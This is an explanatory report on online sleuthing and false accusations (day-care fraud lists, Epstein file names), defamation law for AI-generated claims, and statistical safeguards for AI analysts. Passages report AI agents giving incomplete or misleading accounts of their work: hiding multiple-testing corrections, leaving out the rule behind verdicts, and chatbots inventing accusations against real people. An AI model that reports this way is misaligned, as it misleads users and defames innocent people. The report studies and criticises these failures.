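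Magnuson said she did not know how many of the 539 providers were cheating but had "a strong hunch the number is not zero". She was very likely right. Even if only one provider in 100 cheats, a list of 539 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one cheater, but that doesn't help anyone decide which providers to investigate.

Two other investigators, Cam Higby and Jonathan Choe, told the Seattle radio station KVI (2026) that they had knocked on doors to check whether the listed day cares were operating. At one address, where Higby said the day care had received more than $200,000 in subsidies, a voice inside answered "no" when his companion asked if this was the place. Journalists from The Center Square also visited centres and saw no children, and some of the people they met were hostile. In an interview for KIRO 7's *Washington Somali-run daycares report harassment after claims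 of fraud in other states*, the chairman of the state Republican Party called such visits "credible evidence" and said some residents had told investigators that their homes had never been day cares.

Collecting subsidies for a day care that never existed would be serious fraud. These visits were a fair reason to ask the state about particular addresses, but weak grounds for a public accusation. Nearly all the Somali-speaking providers work from their own homes, so an honest one would look like an ordinary house with no sign. Someone alone with small children may say "no" to get rid of men with a camera. The public directory also leaves out many addresses the state holds, which makes it easier to go to the wrong house.

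A mother in Federal Way said two people banged on the door of her children's day care and frightened them. She had moved to Washington to escape death threats, according to Kent Reporter's *Viral video sparks harassment at child care businesses in Federal Way*. Police who answered a complaint about filming from the pavement found no crime. A Muslim civil rights group told KIRO 7 that the accusations had affected dozens of people, some of whom reported death threats. Nick Brown said in a statement from the Washington State Attorney General's Office that showing up on someone's porch and threatening or harassing them "isn't an investigation". Higby replied that journalists who ask a day care for an application are not harassing anyone.

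Official records support neither side completely. National Review reports that the state audited nearly 2,000 child-care providers in 2025 and referred 14 to its fraud office, and that none of those referrals led to a prosecution. But the lack of prosecutions may mean that nobody looked hard enough. For several years, state auditors could not properly check the federal child-care money because of how the department kept its accounts. When they could, they estimated $27.2 million in questionable payments, according to the Washington State Auditor's Office's *State audit shows overall improvement, recommends increased oversight of child care payments*. Some providers had billed for more care than their attendance records supported, and others had sent no records. The estimate covers providers of every background, and the auditor warns in *Frequently Asked Questions about federal child care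 funds in Washington state* that questioned costs like these do not necessarily indicate fraud.

National Review went further than the door-knocking by comparing business registrations, tax filings and state payments, and by asking the organisations it named for comment. It found oddities such as dead phone numbers and payments to a dissolved company, but acknowledged that some could have reasonable explanations, including data errors.

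Suspicion also spread to people who were not on any list of suspects in Minnesota. Covert (2026) interviewed providers in California and Ohio and an advocate for providers in Alabama for *Childcare Providers Around the Country Are Being Targeted by Vigilante Surveillance*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation. When a San Diego provider told a caller that she had no places left, he sent her a picture of someone in handcuffs. Another man filmed her house and objected that it had no sign. Shirley himself came to her door in January. She can no longer tell real parents from impostors on the phone, so she has turned away every new family, which costs her money. Someone in another California provider's household stays awake all night to keep watch.

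In Ohio, a couple photographed the front of a day-care centre, apparently to show that nobody was using it. The staff park beside the building and enter through a side door. The centre had a waiting list, and state inspectors had found no problems there a few weeks earlier. In Alabama, strangers posing as parents took photographs inside centres run by Black women.

Covert reports no official finding of fraud against any of these providers. Child-care fraud does occur in the same places, though. In 2024 a federal judge sentenced the head of a San Diego learning centre to 27 months in prison and ordered him to repay $3.7 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (*President of UMI Learning Center Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*, 2024). That case ended more than a year before Shirley's video.

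None of these accounts mentions AI. The investigators used directory filters, payment records and phone cameras. An AI agent could build a similar list for all 50 states in an afternoon, but the list would have the same problem if someone told the agent to sort by language.

### Names in the Epstein files

On 30 January 2026 the Justice Department released more than three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in 2019. The pages mixed evidence, internal government messages, anonymous tips and the contents of Epstein's inbox, with no explanation of which was which. A person's name appearing in them is therefore very weak evidence of wrongdoing. Reason's *How Thousands of Randos Like Me Landed in the Epstein Files* (2026) reports that its writer was in the files because the FBI had collected press coverage of itself, and one compilation contained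 both an article about Epstein and the writer's article on an unrelated subject.

After an earlier release of Epstein documents, users of the betting site Polymarket wagered on which celebrity's name would appear. A comedian's name turned up in a newsletter that Epstein had received, and Polymarket's official account called the comedian the "#1 suspect". In DW's *Fact check* (2026), Gianna Grün, head of data journalism at the German broadcaster, suggests asking whether the name came from a newsletter, an email exchange with Epstein himself, or a third person talking about someone else, which can't be determined from the number of mentions.

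Many people hoped to find a "client list" of men who had taken part in Epstein's crimes, but there is no evidence that he kept one, according to the Miami Herald. A spreadsheet summarising calls to an FBI tip line went viral as the client list, and many people kept believing this after journalists explained what it was, as Guidetti describes in University of Wollongong's *Epstein files reveal the power*. Being on the spreadsheet was poor evidence of guilt, because anyone can call a tip line and famous people attract more tips whether or not they have done anything wrong. One caller claimed to have seen babies sacrificed in front of two US presidents, and FBI agents concluded that the timeline made no sense.

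In 2024 PolitiFact checked a viral list of 166 supposed associates of Jeffrey Epstein against newly unsealed court documents and found that the documents did not mention 129 of them. Most were also missing from Epstein's flight logs and address book.

Other people tried to identify names the government had blacked out, claiming that the length of a black bar exactly matched a particular politician's name. If one name in ten would fit a given bar, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, and about 1,000 names in a pool of 10,000 politicians and celebrities would fit. The true name might not be in that pool. The law behind the release allowed the department to black out names largely to protect Epstein's victims, so someone who fills in a bar with a politician's name may be replacing a victim's name with his.

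Representatives Ro Khanna and Thomas Massie could see the unredacted pages as members of Congress, but they still made a mistake. They spent about two hours with the files in February and found six men whose names the department had hidden. Khanna read the names on the House floor. He called the men "wealthy, powerful" and, according to NOTUS's *Khanna Names Six 'Wealthy, Powerful Men' He Claims Were Redacted*, "likely incriminated".

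Two of the six had well-documented ties to Epstein. The other four appeared in a single document, a list of 20 names with photographs. That Friday the deputy attorney general wrote that some of the six had no connection to Epstein and were "completely random people" whose pictures the FBI had used in a lineup years earlier. He was probably referring to these four, according to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*. In a photo lineup, police place a suspect's picture among pictures of people unconnected with the crime.

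Khanna did not accuse the men of a specific crime, and he responded that the public should also be told when someone in the files has no connection to Epstein. The department could have prevented the mistake by labelling the document. It unredacted the names on the Monday night, after Massie had pointed to the document, but did not explain them until four days later. In his speech, Khanna had also asked how many more men the department must be hiding in three million files if he and Massie had found six in two hours. Four of those six had apparently been chosen at random for a lineup, so there was little basis for his extrapolation.

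AI played a smaller part in these errors than in the pictures of masked agents. Its best-documented contribution was fakes, such as an image of a technology executive at dinner beside Epstein. The real files contain a photograph of the executive at a dinner, but Epstein is not in it. AI also helped with legitimate reporting. According to DW, a New York Times editor used AI to write a tool that pulls every search result for a name into a spreadsheet, and reporters then read each mention in context.

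### When online sleuths get it right

Online volunteers made good use of earlier Epstein records. According to Guidetti, they compared his flight logs with public schedules of charity events and worked out who had travelled together, days before news organisations could confirm it. Two dated records that agree on where someone was are much stronger evidence than a name in an inbox.

The best-known success is the work of the Sedition Hunters and similar groups, which contributed to hundreds of cases against people who attacked the US Capitol. They had unusually good footage because thousands of people had filmed the attack and many rioters posted their own videos. The volunteers could follow a man from clip to clip by his jacket and backpack until he showed his face, and some then used face search to find a name. They treated the match as a lead and checked it by looking for the same jacket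 or tattoo in the person's own photographs. The community's usual rule was to send the name to the FBI and keep it off social media, so a wrong guess normally took up only some of an agent's time.

One video showed a man in a hat marked "CFD" throwing a fire extinguisher at police. People online took the letters to mean Chicago Fire Department and named a retired Chicago firefighter, who had been at home in Illinois that day. Strangers called him a murderer. The hat actually came from the fire department in Chester, Pennsylvania, which has the same initials, and a retired firefighter from there later pleaded guilty.

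Scientific image sleuths have an advantage because their evidence is in the published papers. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, who had checked more than 20,000 biomedical papers by eye, reported with two colleagues that 3.8% of them contained problematic duplicated images. In January 2024 the biologist Sholto David, who checks images both by eye and with software, published a list of suspicious images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The institute moved to retract six papers and correct 31. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $15 million to settle a False Claims Act suit that David had brought, and he received a share.

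Anyone who doubts a claim that a paper contains a duplicated image can open the paper and compare the two pictures. This makes the claim unusually safe to make, but the comparison does not show which of a dozen authors made the figure or whether the duplication was deliberate. A careful sleuth therefore reports a problem with the paper and lets the institution, which has the original data, decide who was responsible.

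### How false accusations spread and end

In most of the false accusations, someone with more authority than the crowd passed the claim on. Journalists repeated Tripathi's name, a sheriff's office shared the Kirk picture, a newspaper shared the Idaho picture, and Musk shared the Washington list. Guidetti uses the term "information laundering" for the process by which forum speculation becomes something that "people are saying" and eventually passes for a verified fact. A reader who sees the claim from three accounts may think it has three sources when all three copied the same post.

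Corrections came fairly quickly once a case was national news. Tripathi's took hours, and those for the two Groves took about a day. The lineup explanation came three days after Khanna's speech, and the Minnesota inspections took about a week. Most corrections came from institutions with records or a large audience, such as the police, a newspaper and the Justice Department. The home day-care providers had neither, and no single statement can clear 539 businesses.

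A correction also doesn't undo all the harm. The San Diego provider's address is still easy to find online, and strangers kept calling her. Meta had already rejected the gun shop owner's appeal when fact-checkers cleared him.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

These stories don't show that online crowds are usually wrong. Suppose that one community names 1,000 people, another names 20, and each is wrong about 10. The first has a precision of 99% and the second 50%, but each produces ten false accusations for reporters to write about, so the two would look the same in the news.

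Reporters also see an unrepresentative sample. A correct tip sent to the FBI may never become public, and a court file may not mention the volunteer who sent it. Most accusations probably attract no attention because the person posting them has few followers. Some of these are false, though the people they name may never find out, and others are true but never investigated. Even a famous accusation can remain unresolved after an official check. Minnesota still had open investigations at four of the centres in Shirley's video after its inspectors had visited.

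For the same reason, these cases can't show whether AI has made crowds less accurate. Reddit users made mistakes without AI in 2013, and so did the people who visited day cares in 2026, as far as anyone has reported. The altered faces are the clearest example of AI adding an error, since Grok invented the chin that people compared with a mugshot. Fiorella's impression that such pictures are becoming more common is plausible, but nobody has counted them or how many have led to someone being named.

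The Washington list could eventually provide a rate, at least for one search. It has a known date and a fixed set of 539 providers, and the state audits many providers every year. In a few years, a researcher could compare the share of listed providers with proven fraud to the share among other home day cares of similar size. The researcher would have to include only providers chosen at random for an audit, because the publicity may lead the state to inspect listed providers more closely and so find more wrongdoing among them.

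## Defamation law and AI-assisted accusations

Someone falsely accused online can sue for defamation, the legal claim for false statements that damage a reputation. In the United States, each state has its own defamation law, within limits the Supreme Court has set to protect free speech. A claim generally requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or business, publication to at least one other person, fault and harm.

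A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that whoever published the statement didn't take reasonable care to get it right. A public figure, such as a politician or a celebrity, has to prove "actual malice", which Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite its name, the term doesn't mean ill will. Public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally apply.

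### The post about the clinic

The man with the billing file could have written either of two posts about the invented clinic. The table applies the elements to both.

| Element | "This clinic is committing fraud, the AI found it" | "Billing under this number quadrupled in a month, and the file does not show why" |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Yes. A court can check whether the clinic committed fraud, and it didn't | No. Both halves are true |
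| Identifiable business | Yes | Yes, since anyone can look up the number |
| Publication | Yes | Yes |
| Fault | Probably negligence | None |
| Harm | Threats and perhaps lost patients | Perhaps some, but a true statement gives no claim |

Saying "the AI found it" doesn't help him, because someone who repeats an accusation is generally as liable as whoever made it first. It may also hurt him. Under OpenAI's terms of service, which AEI quotes, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". If he agreed to similar terms and then published an accusation without checking it, the clinic's lawyer could use the terms as evidence of negligence.

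Actual malice would be harder to prove because he believed what he wrote. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself, and that the publisher must have had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. His chat history could reveal such doubts. If the AI analyst had warned him that a takeover might explain the jump, and he left that out, the clinic would have a much stronger case. On a matter of public concern, such as Medicaid fraud, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover damages for actual harm but not punitive damages.

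Adding "in my opinion" wouldn't necessarily protect the first post. The Supreme Court ruled in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can imply a false fact, and "I think this clinic is committing fraud" suggests the writer knows something readers don't. Courts give much more protection to opinions based on disclosed data. If he had posted the monthly totals with a link to the file and written that they looked like fraud to him, readers could have examined the same numbers and disagreed.

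That protection depends on the disclosed facts being accurate and reasonably complete. If he had noticed that a neighbouring clinic stopped billing in the same month but left that out, his post could imply something false. Even the careful sentence could become defamatory if he put it under a photograph of the owner next to a pair of handcuffs.

Reporting the clinic to the state would have carried less legal risk. Most states protect good-faith reports to the authorities, even mistaken ones, and allegations in a court complaint, including one under the False Claims Act, generally can't support a defamation claim. These protections don't cover posting the same allegation online.

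### Verdicts against people who post

In November 2022 Bryan Kohberger murdered four University of Idaho students. Before the police arrested him, Ashley Guillard, a tarot reader in Houston, claimed on TikTok that Rebecca Scofield, a history professor at the university, had arranged the killings and had a romantic relationship with one of the victims. Scofield had nothing to do with the murders. Guillard's claims drew millions of views, according to KIVI, and Scofield sued her that December.

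In June 2024 a federal judge ruled that the statements were defamatory, reasoning that "psychic intuition" cannot create a factual dispute (Particle.news' *Boise Jury Awards $10 Million to Idaho Professor*). That left only the damages for a jury to decide. On 27 February 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors awarded Scofield $10 million, ten times what her lawyers had requested (Audacy's *TikTok tarot reader ordered to pay $10M for falsely accusing professor*). The award consisted of $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $7.5 million in punitive damages, according to WFMD. In October, WRGA's *Idaho professor falsely accused of student murders by TikTok psychic reveals fear* (2026) reported that Scofield had spent sleepless nights guarding her children.

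An AI's analysis can be better evidence than a tarot reading because it can cite records that a court can examine. But a defendant who could say only that the AI had called a clinic fraudulent, without supporting records, would be in much the same position as Guillard. The clinic probably couldn't expect a comparable award, because Guillard spent years accusing a named woman of murder and represented herself in court. A plaintiff who wins $10 million may also be unable to collect it, since few people who post on TikTok have that much.

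In a second Idaho case, a woman who had not attended a drag show got a recording of it, blurred the area around a performer's crotch and claimed that the blur covered exposed genitals. A jury awarded the performer $926,000 in compensatory damages and $250,000 in punitive damages, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in September 2026 (*Posey v. Bushnell*, 2026). The edit made an innocent recording look incriminating, and AI "enhancement" can do the same to a photograph. But someone who posts an enhanced photograph may believe it is accurate, which would make actual malice harder to prove.

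### Suits against AI companies

If the AI analyst itself had written that the clinic was committing fraud, the clinic might also consider suing the company that made the AI. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in the two years to 2025. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reported that no US court had awarded damages in such a suit by late 2025.

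The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, in the first major ruling on AI defamation, the court found for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

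The second ground was fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to produce false statements. The court replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this. He also had not shown actual malice, which he needed to do as a public figure. The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no harm.

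Walters's case was too weak to settle much. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that suits of this kind have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat them. The court's reasoning was narrower, since it relied on what one well-informed reader, Riehl, knew. A disclaimer on a chatbot's page also doesn't reach people who later read the chatbot's accusation in somebody's post. If Riehl had published the summary as fact, Walters would have had a much better claim against him, and possibly a better one against OpenAI.

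Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, falsely claimed that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. The summaries cited sources, but according to the complaint none of them contained the accusation. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false, and the company puts its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out that, unlike Walters, the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of actual losses. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. The ruling did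 not address disclaimers, fault or whether the claim should succeed.

Conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta and settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on his claims. He then advised the company on AI bias. That October he sued Google over 22 outputs that falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and could not name "a single person who was actually misled", as Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

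On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams let the suit continue. Google, like OpenAI, had relied on its disclaimers, but Adams declined to consider them yet because nothing before her established what they said or who had seen them. The Georgia court had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams also noted that Delaware law, unlike the Georgia test Google proposed, doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

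Starbuck had an argument on fault that Walters lacked. He says he complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received two written notices in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If the right people at Google knew about the false statements and could have stopped them but did nothing, a jury might find actual malice. The notices are not yet in evidence, so nobody outside the case knows which statements they covered.

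The ruling is a limited defeat for Google, because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether a claim is possible. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You*, call this standard unusually permissive. For example, Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI. Adams accepted it for now because it could be true. It is almost worthless as evidence, since a chatbot prone to inventing facts could produce a precise number without access to any records of other people's conversations. Google also agreed, for this motion only, to assume that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. The case now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

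### Section 230 and text written by a model

A lawsuit against X, the site that carried the post, would almost certainly fail. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. X is therefore not liable for what its users write about a clinic, even if the clinic has told X that a post is false. The law also protects users, so whoever runs the large account that repeated the man's post would probably be safe if they only shared his words, but they could be liable for any accusation they added.

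The law is unsettled on whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes. The protection doesn't extend to anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. Volokh and Bambauer argue that AI-generated content therefore falls outside it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that a program that composes text does more than select other people's content. The opposing argument is that a model merely rearranges what others have written, in response to a user's request.

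Whether Section 230 protects an AI company may depend on what its model did. If the model accurately quotes a stranger's accusation against a clinic, it acts much like a search engine. If it invents a lawsuit, as Wolf River alleges, no other person provided the information. The most difficult case may be a summary that turns a post calling the clinic's billing "unusual" into a statement that the clinic committed fraud. None of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit relied on Section 230, so Adams had no reason to rule on whether it applied.

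The question is especially difficult for X because it both hosts posts and offers Grok. Section 230 clearly protects X from liability for a user's false claim that a stranger is the masked agent, but it is less clear whether that protection extends to the face Grok generated for that user. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a class action against xAI, Grok's developer, that was filed in January 2026 and includes defamation claims over sexualised fake images. That case may lead to a ruling on AI-generated images before there is one on AI-generated text.

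### England and the European Union

English law is harder on the man with the billing file because a court would expect him to prove that his accusation was true, whereas an American court would usually expect the clinic to prove that it was false. Under the Defamation Act 2013, however, a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, and a business run for profit must show serious financial loss. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, thinks that Walters would probably have struggled in England too, because only one person saw the statement and he didn't believe it. She adds that as people come to trust AI more, it will be harder to argue that readers are sceptical of what it says.

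In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop AI Overviews from linking two publishing companies to scams and dubious business practices. The court rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers, and noted that the sources cited in the overviews did not support the claims, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the overviews as Google's own content, so Google can't rely on the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosts and search engines. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the reasons: the overviews used their own wording, they included claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left the victims with nobody to sue, since no website had made the false claims.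 Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal.

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people in the EU the right to make an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them, and Britain has kept this right. It is much easier to use than a defamation claim because it requires no proof of negligence or reputational damage. But it belongs to individuals, so the clinic's owner could invoke it and a company generally could not.

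Correcting a model is harder than correcting a file, because no single entry contains the false statement. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely said a man had murdered his children. Noyb argued that a disclaimer does not make inaccurate data lawful. A company can block answers about a particular name, but that also blocks true information about everyone with that name.

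### Victims who can't sue and critics who get sued

Even someone with a strong claim may be unable to pursue it. A suit can cost more than a small clinic earns in a year, and it took Scofield more than three years to get a verdict. The deadline for suing is often only one or two years after publication. If the poster is anonymous, the victim must first persuade a court to order the platform to hand over identifying information. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required plaintiffs to first show substantial evidence for their claim, so that officials couldn't use a flimsy suit to identify their critics.

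Thousands of people repeated the false claim about the two Steve Groves, and suing one of them would not have stopped the rest. Members of a large group also usually have no defamation claim when an accusation targets the group as a whole. If someone writes that home day cares in a state are stealing public money, an individual provider normally cannot sue, but may be able to sue over a list that names each one.

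The opposite worry is that people with money will sue critics who are right. Lawyers call such a case a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. The person suing may do so without expecting to win, because the cost of defending the case can be enough to make a critic delete a post.

In 2023 the three behavioural scientists behind Data Colada, a blog that examines the data in published research, published a series of posts about papers by a Harvard professor, who sued them and the university for $25 million. A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024. The posts had shown readers the evidence and explained the reasoning, so the judge treated their conclusions as protected opinion. An amateur who publishes the data behind an accusation can benefit from the same principle. But the dismissal took 13 months, and supporters had donated more than $300,000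 towards the scientists' defence, a sum few amateurs could raise.

The scientists won with an ordinary motion to dismiss. Most states also have anti-SLAPP laws, which are meant to end weak suits sooner. Typically, a defendant who spoke on a public issue can ask for an early ruling, and the judge pauses the costly exchange of evidence until then. The plaintiff must show that the claim has a realistic chance of success, and usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees if they fail. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 that offers similar protection in cross-border cases.

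These motions don't always succeed. In April 2026, a Delaware judge denied Fox News' motion to strike a suit by California Governor Gavin Newsom (*Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC*, 2026). In August, another judge, in Delaware Superior Court, granted one only in part (*Main Line Growth, LLC v. American Polymers Inc*, 2026).

Anti-SLAPP laws can also discourage people with good claims. Medicaid fraud is a public issue, so the man could file an anti-SLAPP motion against the clinic. The clinic should defeat it, because the takeover papers show that the accusation was false and the man could have learned of them with one phone call. A business whose innocence is harder to document might lose at that stage and have to pay its accuser's legal bill.

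## Model behaviours that could reduce false accusations

A better answer from an AI model could prevent a false accusation while an amateur is still examining the data. A defamation suit comes after the harm, and most people who are falsely accused never file one. Researchers have tested several ways to make an AI analyst's statistics more trustworthy, but none of those tests measured false accusations against named people. Many of the behaviours discussed here are only proposals.

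### One request, two answers

Suppose the man with the billing file asks a model for the ten most suspicious of the 8,000 Medicaid providers in his state. The table compares two answers the model could give. All the details are invented.

| | Careless answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Ranks every billing number by growth | Sets aside 60 numbers that belong to public agencies and explains that patient counts are monthly |
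| Expected errors | Gives none | "If this test flags 5% of honest providers, it will flag about 400 of them" |
| Search | Shows the most striking of 14 rankings | Lists all 14 rankings and how often each provider came near the top |
| The clinic | "Billing exploded by 300%, a classic sign of fraud" | "Billing quadrupled in the month a nearby clinic stopped billing, so this may be a takeover" |
| Next step | Offers to draft a post | Names the record or phone call that would settle each case and offers to draft a tip to the state |

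The careful answer may leave him with three providers instead of ten, or with none. It takes longer to read, and he may find it disappointing. But it is more useful for finding fraud, because a provider that stays on the list after these checks is a better lead.

### Checking the data first

Asking what the data measure would prevent mistakes such as comparing a nurse with a county health department, or adding up monthly patient counts. Ashton proposes a routine for this called the "analysis contract". It has three conditions, which the analyst must complete before the AI runs anything:

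1. Write down what the chosen method requires of the data.
2. Check whether this dataset meets those requirements.
3. Choose one main analysis, state what would make you distrust its result, and commit to reporting every analysis you try.

A ranking by growth, for example, requires each billing number to represent the same business throughout. If the data fail a requirement, the contract may call for extra checks or rule out the analysis. For the second condition, Ashton considers plotting the raw data the most important check. A plot of the two clinics' monthly bills would show one falling to zero as the other jumped. For the third, the man could write that he will drop any clinic whose neighbour stopped billing in the same month. He would also have to disclose any stake in the result, such as hoping for a whistleblower's reward.

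Ashton designed the contract for organisations that make claims about cause and effect, and has not tested it in the field. Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, where Claude Code mostly changed its verdicts by leaving out the rule for reaching them, gives some indirect support for the third condition. Ashton warns that someone who asks an AI whether the data are suitable may get a confident yes. The contract therefore needs a reviewer other than the analyst, whom an amateur working alone may not have.

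A model can also help keep users from mistaking a low error rate for a high probability of guilt by stating the base rate and the expected number of false flags. The arithmetic is easy, but the base rate is usually unknown. Making one up would give the answer false precision, so the model would do better to show the result for several plausible rates. Even then, a range that is too low could persuade someone to ignore real fraud in a programme where cheating is common.

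A list of innocent explanations takes little effort to produce and can easily become boilerplate. A note that growth "may reflect mergers or policy changes" could apply to any clinic, so it doesn't help anyone assess a particular one. A useful list includes the evidence to expect under each explanation, including fraud. If the clinic took over another, the other clinic's billing should stop. If payment rates rose, billing should jump in the same month for every provider that uses the same code. If the clinic is billing for treatment it never gave, patients will say they never received it.

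Running such a check may be more effective than telling a model to be careful. In the experiment by Balani and Panda, the model never reached a wrong conclusion about the confounded result, whose summary included a failed check. Asking for complete honesty did not help in the same way. On the study too small to show whether there was an effect, the model made 4 errors in 30 reports with the honesty prompt and 1 in 30 with the neutral one, a difference that could be chance. With the honesty prompt, it also used an average of 1.6 hedging words per report instead of 6.8, so a user who asks for plain speaking may hear too little about the uncertainty in the data.

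### Disclosing every test

A list of every test would let readers judge how much of a striking result comes from running many tests. Current agents often count their tests but put the number where few people will see it. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated data, which had no real effects, three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple comparisons and counted a median of 312 to 378 tests in their reports.

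The agents never used the corrected p-value in the single finding they returned. Depending on the agent, 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in their opening, and 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. Someone who copied the first paragraph into a post would usually leave out the correction. A model should therefore state the number of tests in the same sentence as the result.

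The number of analyses an agent counts is also an unreliable basis for correcting its p-value. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 analyses in its original run, but between 6 and 194 when it repeated the task on portions of the same data. Correcting for 26 raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding would no longer be statistically significant. Such corrections can also hide real effects. Most of the agents' reports on 49 simulated datasets with a true effect used this kind of correction, and the reports kept 30 of the effects. A correction based on how the agent chose its analysis kept 39.

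### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

A complete log of analyses makes it possible to ask how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, short for "multiverse value". A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance would produce such an extreme result in new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often other acceptable analyses would produce a result at least as extreme:

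m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

If only 2% of acceptable analyses give a result as high as the reported one, m is 0.04. Doubling the share allows for results that are extreme in either direction.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the shares with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

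1. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, and of one with no stated belief.
2. Several AI agents take on each role and analyse the same data, logging every statistical model they fit.
3. An AI reviewer discards the analyses with major errors.
4. The remaining results form a reference distribution, and the m-value shows how far out in it the reported result lies.

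Sixty runs produced about 6,000 analyses of whether immigration reduces support for welfare, of which 4,392 passed review. The whole exercise cost about $100. The middle 95% of the results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. In effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

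Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams in this distribution. Of these, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%, more than expected if the teams had drawn their analyses from it at random. One team's negative estimate was more than 12 standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual test, but its m-value was only 0.03.

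A low m-value does not prove that a result is wrong, since the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles some problem properly. The m-value also depends on the roles the agents play. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extreme anti-immigration role would make extreme negative results look more ordinary. Miao and colleagues got similar m-values from another company's agent, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the human results they placed in the extreme 5%.

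The same idea could expose a cherry-picked ranking of clinics. Agents could run all 72 versions of the growth analysis and report how often each clinic came first. But the takeover raised the invented clinic's payments, claims and patient numbers together, so it would rank high in many versions. Agents can use the m-value to detect an unusual choice of method, but not to find an innocent explanation that affects the results of every method.

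### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues' correction tests whether an agent tends to choose an analysis because the result looks good. It requires running the agent again many times:

1. Save the code for the analysis the agent reported, along with its p-value.
2. Draw random portions of the data and run the saved code on each.
3. Separate the portions that give a p-value at least as small as the original from those that don't.
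4. Give the agent its original prompt on portions from both groups, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.

If p is the reported p-value, and the agent chooses the same analysis in a share a of the favourable portions and a share b of the others, then:

corrected p-value = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable portions (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%), so the corrected p-value is about 0.03. This is weaker evidence, but it is still significant at the usual 5% level.

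In 99 simulated datasets with no real effects, the agent reported a significant finding in 98% before the correction and 5.1% after it. But when Gunsilius and colleagues added a moderate real effect, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. Each of those corrections took 240 reruns of the agent.

The method assumes that the user wrote the prompt before seeing the data, so it does not cover someone who steers the search message by message. It also suits claims about a whole programme better than claims about one business, because a random tenth of the providers in a billing file would usually leave out the clinic the man wants to accuse.

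### Preregistering for a later model

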